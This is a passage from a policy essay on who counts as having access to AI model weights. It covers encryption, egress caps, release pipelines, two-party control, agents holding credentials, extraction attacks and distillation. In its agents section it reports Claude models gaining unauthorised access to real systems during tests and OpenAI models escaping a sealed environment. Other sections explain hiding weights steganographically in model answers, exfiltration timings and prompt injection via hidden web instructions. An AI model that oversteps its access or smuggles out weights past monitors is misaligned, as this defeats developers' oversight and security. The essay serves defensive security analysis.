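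Quantisation stores each weight less precisely but still produces a complete, working model. The quantised model may answer some questions worse, and its smaller size makes it easier to steal. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, changes the weights slightly and leaves most of the model's abilities intact. A definition of access that covered only the original file would miss both kinds of copy. A checkpoint saved partway through training should also count once the model is capable enough to matter, since a thief could finish the training.

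Some fine-tuning produces an adapter, a small file that records only the changes to a base model. An adapter doesn't work without its base model, so someone who has just the adapter for a secret model can't use it. If the base model is public, the adapter is all a thief needs. Whether part of a model gives someone a usable copy therefore depends on what else they can get.

Engineers split a model into shards in two main ways. They can give each chip several of the model's layers, which are the successive stages of its calculation, or they can cut every layer into strips and give each chip one strip of each. With strips, the chips have to exchange results at every step. Either way, one shard produces nothing sensible on its own. But a well-funded thief with seven of eight shards could probably train a replacement for the last one at far less than the cost of the whole model, and some models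 still work tolerably after researchers remove several layers. A definition of possession should therefore cover a substantially complete set of shards, or a thief could escape it by leaving out a few files. It should also cover anyone who can collect the shards one by one, because a person with permission to read the folder that contains all eight can gain possession of the model.

Weights in a running chip's memory are usually decrypted, so someone with full control of the server can often copy them to a file, unless the hardware encrypts that memory to keep out even the server's administrators. The memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a thief who unplugs and takes the server gets nothing from the chips, although its disks may hold a copy. Being able to read the memory while the server runs therefore matters more than being able to take the server.

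A modern encryption key can have about 10 to the power of 77 possible values, so nobody can unlock an encrypted file by guessing its key. This makes the file safer than a vial in a locked box, which a thief with enough time can break open. But a thief can keep the encrypted file for years in case the key leaks. Developers commonly encrypt a file with one key, then encrypt that key with a master key kept in a separate key service. If someone steals only the encrypted file, the developer can re-encrypt its own copies and destroy the old master key, which makes the stolen file permanently useless. United States export rules already treat some properly encrypted data as if it had not left the country. A definition for weights could likewise say that an encrypted file without its key is not a usable copy.

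**Keys.** A key of this kind is 32 bytes long, so a person can write it on a slip of paper. With the common arrangement of two keys, few people ever see the master key, but anyone who may ask the key service to unlock a file can use it. These users resemble the locksmith in the select agent guidance, who counts as having access because he can make the key. If one engineer can read the encrypted file and another can use the key, neither can get a usable copy without help, so neither has access under a test based on barriers a person can open alone. If the encrypted file then appears on a public website, the engineer with the key gains access, even though nobody has changed her permissions. A developer that keeps separate lists for files and keys would have to notice this and compare the lists.

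### How long it takes to move a terabyte

Suppose a hypothetical model has one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, so a complete copy takes up one terabyte. The developer splits each copy across eight chips, with 125 gigabytes on each, and runs 500 copies to serve its customers. This takes 4,000 chips, none of which holds a complete copy. But if each server has eight chips, as is common, every server holds a complete copy in memory, and someone with full control of any one server could assemble a usable copy.

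The next problem for a thief is getting it out. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so the time depends on how fast the connection carries data:

| Connection speed | Complete set (1 terabyte) | Half-size compressed set | One shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
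| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | nearly 5 days | 28 hours |

This is why a developer can protect weights by limiting outbound traffic. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. It called the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other new security measures. Over time, it expects to lower them until an attacker who had taken over much of its systems would still find it very difficult to get a model out before Anthropic noticed. Its security systems can also block unusual traffic. The select agent program's guidance on break-ins also relies on delaying a thief until help arrives. But a laboratory could not protect microbes by limiting how fast material leaves, because a thief needs to carry out only a speck.

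Limits on outbound traffic are practical because a language model's ordinary output is small. If each of the 500 servers produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, together they send out about 160 megabits of text a second, though formatting and images would add to that. If the developer capped total outbound traffic at 200 megabits a second, a thief using all the spare capacity would need more than two days to move a terabyte, and traffic would be at the cap the whole time.

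A limit on each server would be much weaker. At 10 megabits a second per server, a thief who controlled all 500 could send a different piece from each and finish in 27 minutes. The cap also has to apply at the outer boundary, because the developer's software moves full copies of the weights between machines inside that boundary whenever it starts a new server. The cap does not stop someone who copies the weights onto a portable drive, or an engineer who can raise the limit. A thief might also send one megabit a second and finish in three months, although by then the developer may have released a better model.

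It is less clear whether a cap on how fast data can leave the cluster should change who counts as having access. An engineer who works with the weights every day should still count, even if the cap keeps her from quickly copying them to her own machines, just as a researcher who handles a culture possesses it even if guards search her bag at the gate. There is a better case for exempting a network engineer who could reach the weights only by an unusual route. The select agent program exempts some locksmiths when an intrusion detection system protects the door, and a cap that someone monitors could serve the same purpose. The exemption would be reasonable only if the developer had tested the cap and the engineer could not change it.

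### When copies have leaked

A limit on outbound traffic does not help when a developer gives copies to others. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for it. About a week later someone posted a link on the online forum 4chan that let anyone download the files. The largest model had 65 billion weights and took up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Meta sent takedown requests, but it could not recover the copies already downloaded. After the leak, its list of approved applicants was no longer a fair guide to who had the weights.

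In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The files were a quantised, or reduced-precision, version of an older Mistral model, and Mensch said they carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help identify a copy. Other users soon converted the files to a standard format and built new models from them, so the copy was usable despite its reduced precision. A watermark can help a developer trace a leak, much as genetic markers led the FBI to RMR-1029, but only after someone finds a copy.

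Attackers gained access to model weights in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs openly available models for other businesses. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026) reports that they entered the company's internal network with an employee's credentials and that the compromised data included some customers' model weights. A second breach followed on 24 October, through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' equipment. Accounts differ on which breach exposed the weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says partly built models were exposed in the first, while the Russian business outlet Инк lists weights among the data compromised after the second.

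These accounts don't identify the models or establish that the attackers got complete files. Because Fireworks specialises in open models, the weights were probably customers' fine-tuned versions of models that anyone can download. If so, even a stolen adapter could have given the attackers a usable copy. A customer that listed only its own staff as having access to its weights would have left out the Fireworks employee whose credentials the attackers used, and everyone at the cloud provider.

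## Programs that read weights

Training jobs, backups and other programs do most reads of model weights, opening the files under service accounts with no employee involved. Google (2019) similarly distinguished access to its users' data by staff, such as someone in user support, from access by its services.

The select agent definition covers only individuals, so applying it literally to model weights can miss access gained through a program. A nightly backup job opens the weight files under a service account, which is not an individual, so under the definition nobody had access. The definition gives the same result if an engineer adds a line to the job's code that writes a copy to his private storage. That result must be wrong, because the engineer now has a usable copy, which he got without needing permission to read the file himself.

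The second half of the definition, the ability to gain possession, works better here. If a laboratory bought a robotic freezer that delivers tubes to a hatch, the robot could not have access, but anyone able to order a tube from it would, because they could gain possession of one. The Federal Select Agent Program already counts IT staff whose access is "direct or otherwise", and an engineer who gets the weights through a program has indirect access.

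### One release, step by step

Take a one-terabyte model that a developer wants to move from its training cluster to the servers that will run it for customers. A release program does the work under a service account that can read the finished weights and write to the servers. It fetches the files, decrypts them, converts them to a compact format and copies them to each data centre. People can interfere at eight points:

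| Point in the release | What someone there could do |
|---|---|
| Writing the code | Add an instruction that sends a second copy elsewhere |
| Approving the code | Let such an instruction through |
| Building the program | Swap in a different program while turning the source code into a runnable file |
| Editing the configuration | Change the destination, which often sits in a settings file outside the code |
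| Starting the job | Launch some other program under the same service account |
| Holding the service account's credential | Read the weights directly, without running the release program |
| Reading temporary storage or backups | Copy decrypted files that the conversion left behind |
| Reading the logs | Find a credential that the program printed by mistake |

The approver is the only one who cannot act alone, because somebody else has to write the change first. Any of the others might succeed without help if the developer has no further controls.

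Several of these people never write code. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust*, which introduced a product for checking software before it runs, warned that an insider could bypass code tests and deploy something untrusted, because deployment controls relied on the identity of the person deploying. Someone who can read temporary storage doesn't need to control any program, because she can copy a file. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body for AI developers, recommends encrypting weights in databases, file systems and backups. Reading logs, like reading the laboratory databases in the select agent guidance, gives access only if the records contain information that would let the reader reach the weights or the pathogen.

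### Whoever controls the program

The table suggests that anyone who can change what a program does with the weights has the same access to them as the program. This extends the select agent guidance, which treats locksmiths as having access because they could cut a key. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the company's internal controls as of May 2024, which have a similar aim for user data. An employee acting alone should not be able to "directly or indirectly access" the data without authorisation and a justification. An engineer who alters a program to get at the data would be accessing it indirectly.

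The principle gives sensible results in some simple cases. An operator who can only press a button that starts the release does not have access, because the program sends the weights to the same servers whoever presses it. If the start command lets him type in a destination, he has access. A researcher who tests the model by sending it questions does not have access, because she gets only answers. But if her test code runs inside the program that has loaded the weights, she has access, because the code could also write them to a file.

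This definition wrongly counts a product manager as having access if she edits the standing instructions that a hosted model receives before each conversation. In a sense she changes what the program does with the weights, since the chips now multiply them by different numbers, but she can't get a copy of the weights that way. A narrower definition fixes this. A person has access if they can make a program that holds the weights send the weights somewhere the person can reach, or make it run code the person chooses.

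Outside software is harder to classify. Release programs usually depend on free libraries that strangers maintain, and a maintainer could add a harmful line to one of them. Google acknowledges that it often lacks the same review controls for every change that outside developers make to such code. Under the locksmith guidance, a locksmith needs an FBI check only if he can trace the key to the door. By analogy, a maintainer who doesn't know which companies run her library would not count as having access. That limit is weak for a popular library, because its users are often public knowledge. Instead of listing the maintainer, the developer can stay on one version of the library and review each update before adopting it, which takes away her ability to change the program on her own.

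Someone who controls a program also has no more access than the program does. According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), the company's research environment sends traffic only to internet addresses on an approved list. Someone who controls a job there can make more copies of the weights inside the environment but should not be able to send one to their own machine outside it. An engineer who works in the environment every day still counts as having access, since she handles the weights there, but a contractor who can alter one sealed job and cannot reach its storage might not.

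### Does this include most engineers?

The obvious objection is that the principle would cover most of a developer's technical staff. If 400 engineers and researchers can each run their own code under a shared research account that can read checkpoints, all 400 have access, though perhaps only 20 have ever opened a checkpoint. Vetting 400 people, ten times the number at an average select agent laboratory, would be slow and expensive, and a list that includes nearly everyone doesn't help a security team decide whom to watch.

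Narrowing the definition would not solve this, because the list is accurate. If any of the 400 can take a copy alone, leaving 380 of them off the list doesn't make the weights safer. The developer can shorten the list honestly by changing its systems so that fewer people can act alone, and Google describes how that works on Borg, the system that runs its internal jobs:

1. At least one engineer other than the author must approve most code before it enters the company's main repository. Settings that go with the program pass through the same review, so nobody can quietly change a destination.
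2. An isolated build system, which the engineers who request builds cannot enter, turns the code into a runnable program. It also issues a signed certificate that records the source code and a cryptographic checksum, which changes if anyone alters the program.
3. When someone starts a job, Borg checks it against the policy for that service account. A job that fails the check doesn't start, even if the person who launched it has permission to launch jobs.
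4. Only then does the job receive the credentials it uses to prove its identity to other services.

With these controls, the author can't merge her change without an approver, and the operator can launch only what others have reviewed. If the credentials also expire quickly, a stolen one soon stops working. Each person can open some of the barriers, but no one can open all of them alone, so no one has access through this pipeline under the select agent test.

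Two dishonest people could still cooperate. If each of 50 employees can be trusted with 98 per cent confidence, as Nevo assumes, the chance that at least one is untrustworthy is nearly two-thirds, and the chance that at least two are is about 26 per cent. Those two would also have to find each other and hold the right roles. But a dishonest programmer may not need an accomplice if her reviewer is careless, so the protection depends on how closely people read each other's code.

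Google's system also lets a developer override the check in an emergency by giving a written justification. The system logs the job and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service account. Anyone who can use this override on a program that reads weights has access, because a notification doesn't stop the copying. The select agent program exempts some locksmiths when an alarm protects the door, but that alarm summons guards, who may arrive while the thief is still inside. Copying a terabyte at 10 gigabits a second takes 13 minutes, so someone would have to read the notification and stop the job within that time.

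A second exception matters more for AI developers. Google says that human review before deployment does not suit the iterative development of machine-learning code, and it uses other controls there. Researchers may change their training code many times a day, and the code has to load the weights to be useful. The reply to the objection therefore works well for a release pipeline, which changes slowly, but much less well for a research cluster. In a research cluster, the developer has to either treat the researchers as having access or give them smaller models and separate accounts so that fewer of them can reach the important weights.

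### What developers have published about two-party control

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended two-party control for all systems that develop, train, host or deploy leading models. No one would have persistent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a co-worker for it, giving a business reason and a time limit. Anthropic was still putting this into practice at the time, and compared it to the two keys that open the most secure vaults.

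OpenAI's 2024 post describes AccessManager, an internal service that sends access requests to the approvers named in company policy. Access to storage that contains model weights requires more than one approval and expires unless renewed. OpenAI also requires several people to approve code before it is merged into the deployed version. It restricts who can create or trigger the automated pipelines that build its infrastructure because those pipelines can read secrets, which is the same reasoning as the principle above. OpenAI adds that research sometimes requires exceptions, with other controls to compensate.

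According to its 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic required two-party control for "any employee" who needs the weights. For the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, it added extra reviews on some changes, cryptographic signatures on every change, and named teams to own the most sensitive files. It also limited employees' devices to approved software, though it claimed only that this blocks less sophisticated malware. That limit protects laptops more than pipelines. Anthropic also said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

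According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), by February 2026 the company required manual review of all code before it entered a shared codebase. Accounts with high privileges in its cloud systems had to log in again every hour, and those systems rejected sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with a valid credential. The hourly logins and location restrictions make a stolen service account credential harder to use.

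The two-party rules for opening weight files apply to people. Nobody approves each run of the nightly backup job, so its service account has the persistent access that the rules deny to employees. Code review protects that account. If a developer requires two approvals to open a weight file but only one to change the backup program, changing the program is the easier way to get the weights.

### AI agents that hold credentials

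An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses the next step, for example by editing files or running commands until it finishes a task. By 2026 agents were writing much of the code in these pipelines. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reported that the company's model, Claude, wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases in May. In August Anthropic put the share at a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), so agents may also come to operate the barriers.

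An agent has access to its own weights only if its credentials or tools let it reach a place where a copy is stored. Running on the weights isn't enough, because they sit in the memory of the servers that generate its output, while its commands usually run on another machine.

People supervise these agents unevenly. In February Anthropic reported that most users of its coding agent let it make code changes and run simple commands without asking. Some autonomous agents ran in sandboxes (isolated environments) and others did not. An automated supervisor checked at least a tenth of code edits and commands for more than 90 per cent of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week, which other models filtered and summarised. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Very rarely, the model used credentials in ways the user had not intended. Anthropic has since extended its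 monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

A company could treat an agent as a tool of the person who started it. That works if the agent runs with that person's permissions, because it can't reach anything that person couldn't already reach. But many agents will have their own service accounts. Suppose an engineer with no permission to read weights uses a shared agent that investigates failed releases, and the agent's account can read the storage where the weights are kept for release. Unless something reliably makes the agent refuse to give her a copy, she can get the weights through it, and so can the 200 colleagues who can instruct it. Anyone whose text the agent reads might also be able to, such as the author of a web page with hidden instructions.

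The tool view does not fit an agent that does something nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a contractor's test environment had one. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment. Both companies paused some training afterwards (Nolan 2026). In their August posts, neither company reported that an agent had taken model weights.

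Such agents can arguably still be called tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that, by Anthropic's account, Claude was following its exercise's general instructions. It also classes the episode as unauthorised resource acquisition, because Claude continued after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. The people who started these tests had not chosen the real targets and may not have had the skill to break into them. If an agent reached model weights in the same way, a list of people would include at most an evaluator who neither wanted the weights nor could have got them alone.

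A developer's access list should therefore include the agent as well as the people who can instruct it. An entry might give the model version, the service account, what the account can read, and the employee responsible for it. An agent can't undergo an FBI check. The nearest equivalent is testing before release, but in a later assessment of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic said its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Agents also make it harder to estimate risk by counting who has access, because a thousand copies of one model share the same faults, whereas Nevo's 50 employees were independent risks.

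Two-party approval should count an engineer and the agent she directs as one party and require another person to review their change. Otherwise, if the system records the agent as the author, she could approve a change she requested herself. The same problem arises if a model reviews the change and the author can influence the model. In February Anthropic used both manual review and a Claude-based review that could not block a change, so a person still made the decision.

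### Do any policies name agents?

No published policy from Anthropic or OpenAI appears to name AI agents among those with access to weights. The closest measure is in Anthropic's August post, which reports that a security drive begun in April cut the number of both staff and "automated accounts" with permanent permission to enter the systems where the company keeps weights or customer data. Automated accounts would include those used by agents, but also those used by ordinary backup jobs, and the post does not define access. OpenAI's 2024 post similarly lets only authorised "workloads and users" retrieve secrets such as service account credentials, so programs as well as people can hold them.

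*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a governance proposal from outside the companies on how developers use their most advanced models internally, defines "privileged access" as something that individuals in a company or "AI systems themselves" can have. The term refers to access to the internally deployed AI system, which may mean only the ability to use it. The definition still includes AI systems, whereas the select agent rules had no reason to include machines.

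Counting automated accounts would catch an agent that has its own service account but miss one that an engineer runs on her own machine with her credentials, because the logs would attribute every file it opened to her.

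## Inference endpoints: using a model without holding its weights

A customer who sends questions to an inference endpoint gets only answers, so she has no access under the narrower definition for programs. The wording of the select agent rule suggests that she does have access, because it gives the "ability to carry, use, or manipulate" an agent as an example of possession, and she can use the model.

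### Does using a model count as possessing it?

Read literally, the rule would give every customer of an AI service access to the weights:

1. A person who possesses a thing has access to it.
2. Being able to use a thing is an example of possessing it.
3. A customer is able to use the model, and using a model means computing with its weights.
4. Every customer therefore possesses the weights and has access to them.

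A developer with millions of customers would then have to put each of them through an FBI check. HHS's wording counts the ability to use, and anyone with an email address and a payment card can sign up for most AI services, so even people who had never opened an account would have access.

Some people would have access without knowing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic's model, Claude, over ten days. The customers thought the answers came from Kimi, but on the literal reading they possessed Claude's weights at the time.

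The third premise is hard to deny. The customer decides what the model works on, and most people would call that using the model, though someone could say that she uses a service and only the developer uses the weights. The second premise is the weak one. In the rule, "use" appears in parentheses after "possession", as an illustration of what possession involves. Carrying, using and manipulating are things a person does with a vial in her hand. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires everyone with access to have suitable education, training or experience to "handle or use" the agents, which makes sense for a technician at a bench but not for someone typing a question into a web page.

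The rule did not need to separate using a pathogen from holding it, because people can do very little with a pathogen that someone else holds. The nearest case is a drug company that pays a registered laboratory to test a vaccine against live plague bacteria. The company chooses the experiment and receives the results, but only the laboratory's approved staff handle the bacteria, and nothing in the definition suggests that the company's scientists need approval. An inference endpoint resembles that laboratory, except that it accepts requests from millions of strangers and usually no person reviews a request before the machine carries it out.

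That difference gives the literal reader a better argument, based on the rule's purpose. The government controls access to pathogens because people could do harm with them, and people can also do harm with a model through an endpoint alone. Anthropic describes a case in which criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a stolen API key, which is a credential for an endpoint, for about three weeks to attack other organisations, without needing the weights. The case is a good reason to control who uses a model, but a poor reason to put users and holders on the same list, because a developer can stop a user in ways that do not work on someone with a copy of the weights.

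### Using, modifying and holding

A person uses a model if they can send it inputs and receive outputs while the weights stay on machines that someone else controls. A person modifies a model if they can also change the weights that produce their outputs, but cannot take the changed weights away. A person holds a model if they have a usable copy of its weights.

Customers can modify a model through a provider's fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples, perhaps a few thousand questions with the desired answers, and the provider trains the model to match them. Often the training produces an adapter and leaves the base model unchanged. The provider stores the result on its own machines and gives the customer a private endpoint for it.

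| | Using | Modifying through a service | Holding a usable copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person can do | Ask for anything, within the provider's limits | Also change how the model responds, which can weaken its refusals | Run it, alter it, copy it and give it away |
| Can the developer refuse a request? | Yes | Yes, with filters outside the model, and it can reject training examples | No |
| Can the developer monitor use? | Yes, if it keeps records | Yes, including the training examples | No |
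| Can the developer cut the person off? | Yes | Yes, and it can delete the modified version | No |

These powers are imperfect. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, said in testimony to the United States Senate that the leading American companies have mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse, and that they have to weigh prevention against keeping their products easy to use. Anthropic reports that state-linked researchers evaded its controls by going through resellers and abusing arrangements under which the company does not keep customers' data. Still, a developer that finds such a user can close the account, but it can do nothing to a copy of the weights on someone else's server.

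Customers who can fine-tune a model are closer to being holders than ordinary customers are, because they can use the same kind of training that a thief could use to remove a stolen model's refusals. The provider can limit this by screening the training examples, testing the resulting model, and running separate filters that the customer's training does not affect. A customer who gets past all of these safeguards has a more dangerous model to use, but she still depends on the provider to run it. If the service lets her download the fine-tuned weights, as some hosts of openly available models do, she becomes a holder.

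A product's appearance does not show whether its users hold the model's weights. Two phone apps may look identical, although one sends each question to a data centre and the other runs a small model on the phone. A user of the second app has the weights on her phone, perhaps encrypted. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying models that grade other models' answers, notes that theft of weights or designs is a particular threat for models on phones and other devices, since attackers may physically have the device.

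### Recovering weights by asking questions

A customer who could work out a model's weights from its answers would then hold the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes how researchers did this for a small part of several commercial models. They targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The model uses those scores to pick the next token.

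The last layer of a language model can be exposed through its outputs because it produces many more numbers than it takes in. In the largest LLaMA model, it turns 8,192 internal numbers into 32,000 scores, so it is a table of about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the model. Because all 32,000 scores come from only 8,192 numbers, they cannot all vary independently. An attacker who collects the scores for slightly more than 8,192 different questions will find that, after a certain point, each new set is a combination of the earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this starts to happen reveals the model's width, which is how many internal numbers it uses.

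The same calculation also gives the attacker the last layer, *W*, multiplied by an unknown square matrix, *G*. For the largest LLaMA model, *G* would contain another 67 million numbers.

Commercial endpoints did not return all the scores. OpenAI's returned the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but customers could add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers gave four tokens at a time a bonus large enough to bring them into the top five, compared their probabilities with that of a reference token, and subtracted the bonus. They repeated this for the rest of the vocabulary.

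"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes recovering the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with the company's permission, for $4 and $12 in queries. The researchers also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths but asked them not to publish the figures. They estimated that extracting the last layers of the two versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but chose not to do it. They later deleted the data from the attack, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive.

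Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover layers before the last one, because those layers involve steps that this kind of algebra cannot undo. Methods that recover an entire network work only on very small networks with a simple design.

Work since then has so far recovered more facts about models but not more of their weights. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), the queries that the 2024 attack relied on no longer work on the major models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes an endpoint that gives only the probability of each token it produces. The researchers tested their method on 32 openly available models whose true sizes they could look up. Their width estimates were off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four models.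 They also timed how long each model took to begin answering, which helped them estimate its number of layers and total number of weights. For models with at least three billion weights, those estimates were off by about 53 per cent on average.

The method needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of weights. At a dollar per million tokens, a rough estimate of a model's size would cost more than $200,000. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper than the 2024 attack, but it also finds a dimension, which measures how much information passes through that layer. A competitor might pay for such facts, but they aren't enough to run the model.

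A customer of an inference endpoint can have access to the model's weights if most of them are already public. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, notes that researchers have recovered the private final layer of text classifiers built on a public model. Combined with the public part, that layer gives an attacker the complete weights. A customer able to carry out this attack can gain possession of the model by querying it, so she would have access under the select agent test. No published method comes close to recovering a large model whose weights are all secret, so its customers do not have access. That conclusion depends on current research, and a definition should let a regulator or developer revise it.

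### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A customer could also receive weights if someone inside the developer hid them in the model's answers. An attacker who controls a server that runs the model could make its word choices encode the weights, a few bits at a time, and send the answers to an accomplice with an ordinary account. Hiding a message inside something that looks innocent is called steganography.

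Sending the weights out this way would be slow. Suppose each of the 500 servers in the earlier one-terabyte example produces 10,000 tokens a second, and each token can carry one hidden bit. One server would need about 25 years to send the whole model, even if all its answers went to the accomplice. All 500 servers together would need 19 days, but the accomplice would have to be the developer's only customer. Hiding more bits in each token would be faster but would make the text stranger.

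Research on detecting such messages relies on the fact that a model writes by a known procedure. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software chooses a token according to those probabilities. An answer that carries hidden data has to depart from this procedure. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the traffic from inference servers for such departures, which also limits how much a thief can hide without being noticed. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same problem with a statistical test that remains reliable however often a monitor looks at the data. Any such check has to run on a machine the attacker does not control.

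The accomplice in this scheme cannot get the weights without help, so under the select agent test he has no access until he has received enough of them to run the model. The person who controls the server and the engineers who run the serving machines have had access all along.

### Copying a model's behaviour

The more common way to profit from another company's endpoint is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The trainer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and uses its answers to train a weaker model, called the student, to give similar ones. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

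A student model trained by distillation has its own weights and may differ from the teacher in size and design. A company that distils Claude therefore has the student's weights but none of Claude's. Writers sometimes blur this distinction, as Uren (2026) does in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* by using "model extraction" as another name for distillation. *JudgeStealer* and *From Models to Services* both distinguish copying what a model does from recovering its parameters, and a definition of access has to do the same.

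American developers say that Chinese companies have distilled their models on a large scale. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI first said it was reviewing evidence against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, then accused it of trying to "free-ride" on American work in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It attributed the activity to the companies using internet addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

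By September Anthropic was accusing seven companies. It gave figures for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | None |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
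| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The rows cover different periods, so the table is not a fair ranking of the companies. Anthropic had also given an earlier figure for Alibaba. In June it told two senators that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That period overlaps with the one in the table.

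Many of these campaigns tried to collect Claude's reasoning, the text it produces before it answers, because a student model learns more from reasoning than from answers alone. Anthropic says Alibaba added an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning. Claude normally returns only a coded reference to its full reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved those references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

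In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. It named six companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called a similar White House accusation in the spring "pure slander". DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations when Liu wrote.

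Anthropic counted the exchanges in its own logs and decided for itself who was behind them. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. The government's advisory makes the accusation more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the companies. None of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models.

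The dispute over the figures matters less for defining access, because nobody alleges that a company got Claude's weights this way. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens of output, at about four bytes a token, they would total about 600 gigabytes. That is more than half the size of the hypothetical one-terabyte model, but none of it would be weights. A limit on outbound traffic would not have stopped the exchanges, because the answers left as ordinary output.

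### Should a definition of access cover distillation?

The case for covering distillation is that it may give a company something similar to what a thief gets from stolen weights, a capable model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. In its research, a model distilled from a leading one could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. If the aim is to keep such abilities away from certain people, it seems odd to vet an engineer who might copy the weights but ignore a company that collects 151 million of a model's answers.

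A definition of access has to separate people who have it from people who don't. It can't separate distillers, who train their own models on another model's answers, from other customers. Any customer can save answers. Distillers differ in how many they collect and how they coordinate their accounts, so no barrier lets some customers distill and stops others. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each query in such an attack looks plausible on its own, and that evidence builds up only over many requests. A definition that covered distillation would therefore count everyone who used the model as having access.

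The remedies also differ. Developers protect weights by limiting how many people can reach them. To counter distillation, Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts, asks suspicious users to prove their identity, blocks requests and gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. In October it said early results showed that these safeguards had cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 per cent, EconoTimes reported. Few of these measures would help against an engineer with permission to read the weight files.

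Distillation is therefore a separate harm and needs its own rule. This separation would be harder to defend if student models came to match the models they were trained to imitate, because guarding the weights would then protect much less. Even then, the sensible response would be to control outputs more tightly, because classifying customers as having access to the weights would not slow a distiller down.

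### Using a restricted model without permission

Restricting who can use a model also makes it harder to distil. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Claude Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. It considered Mythos Preview capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks and gave it only to selected organisations, but unauthorised people were using it within hours of the announcement.

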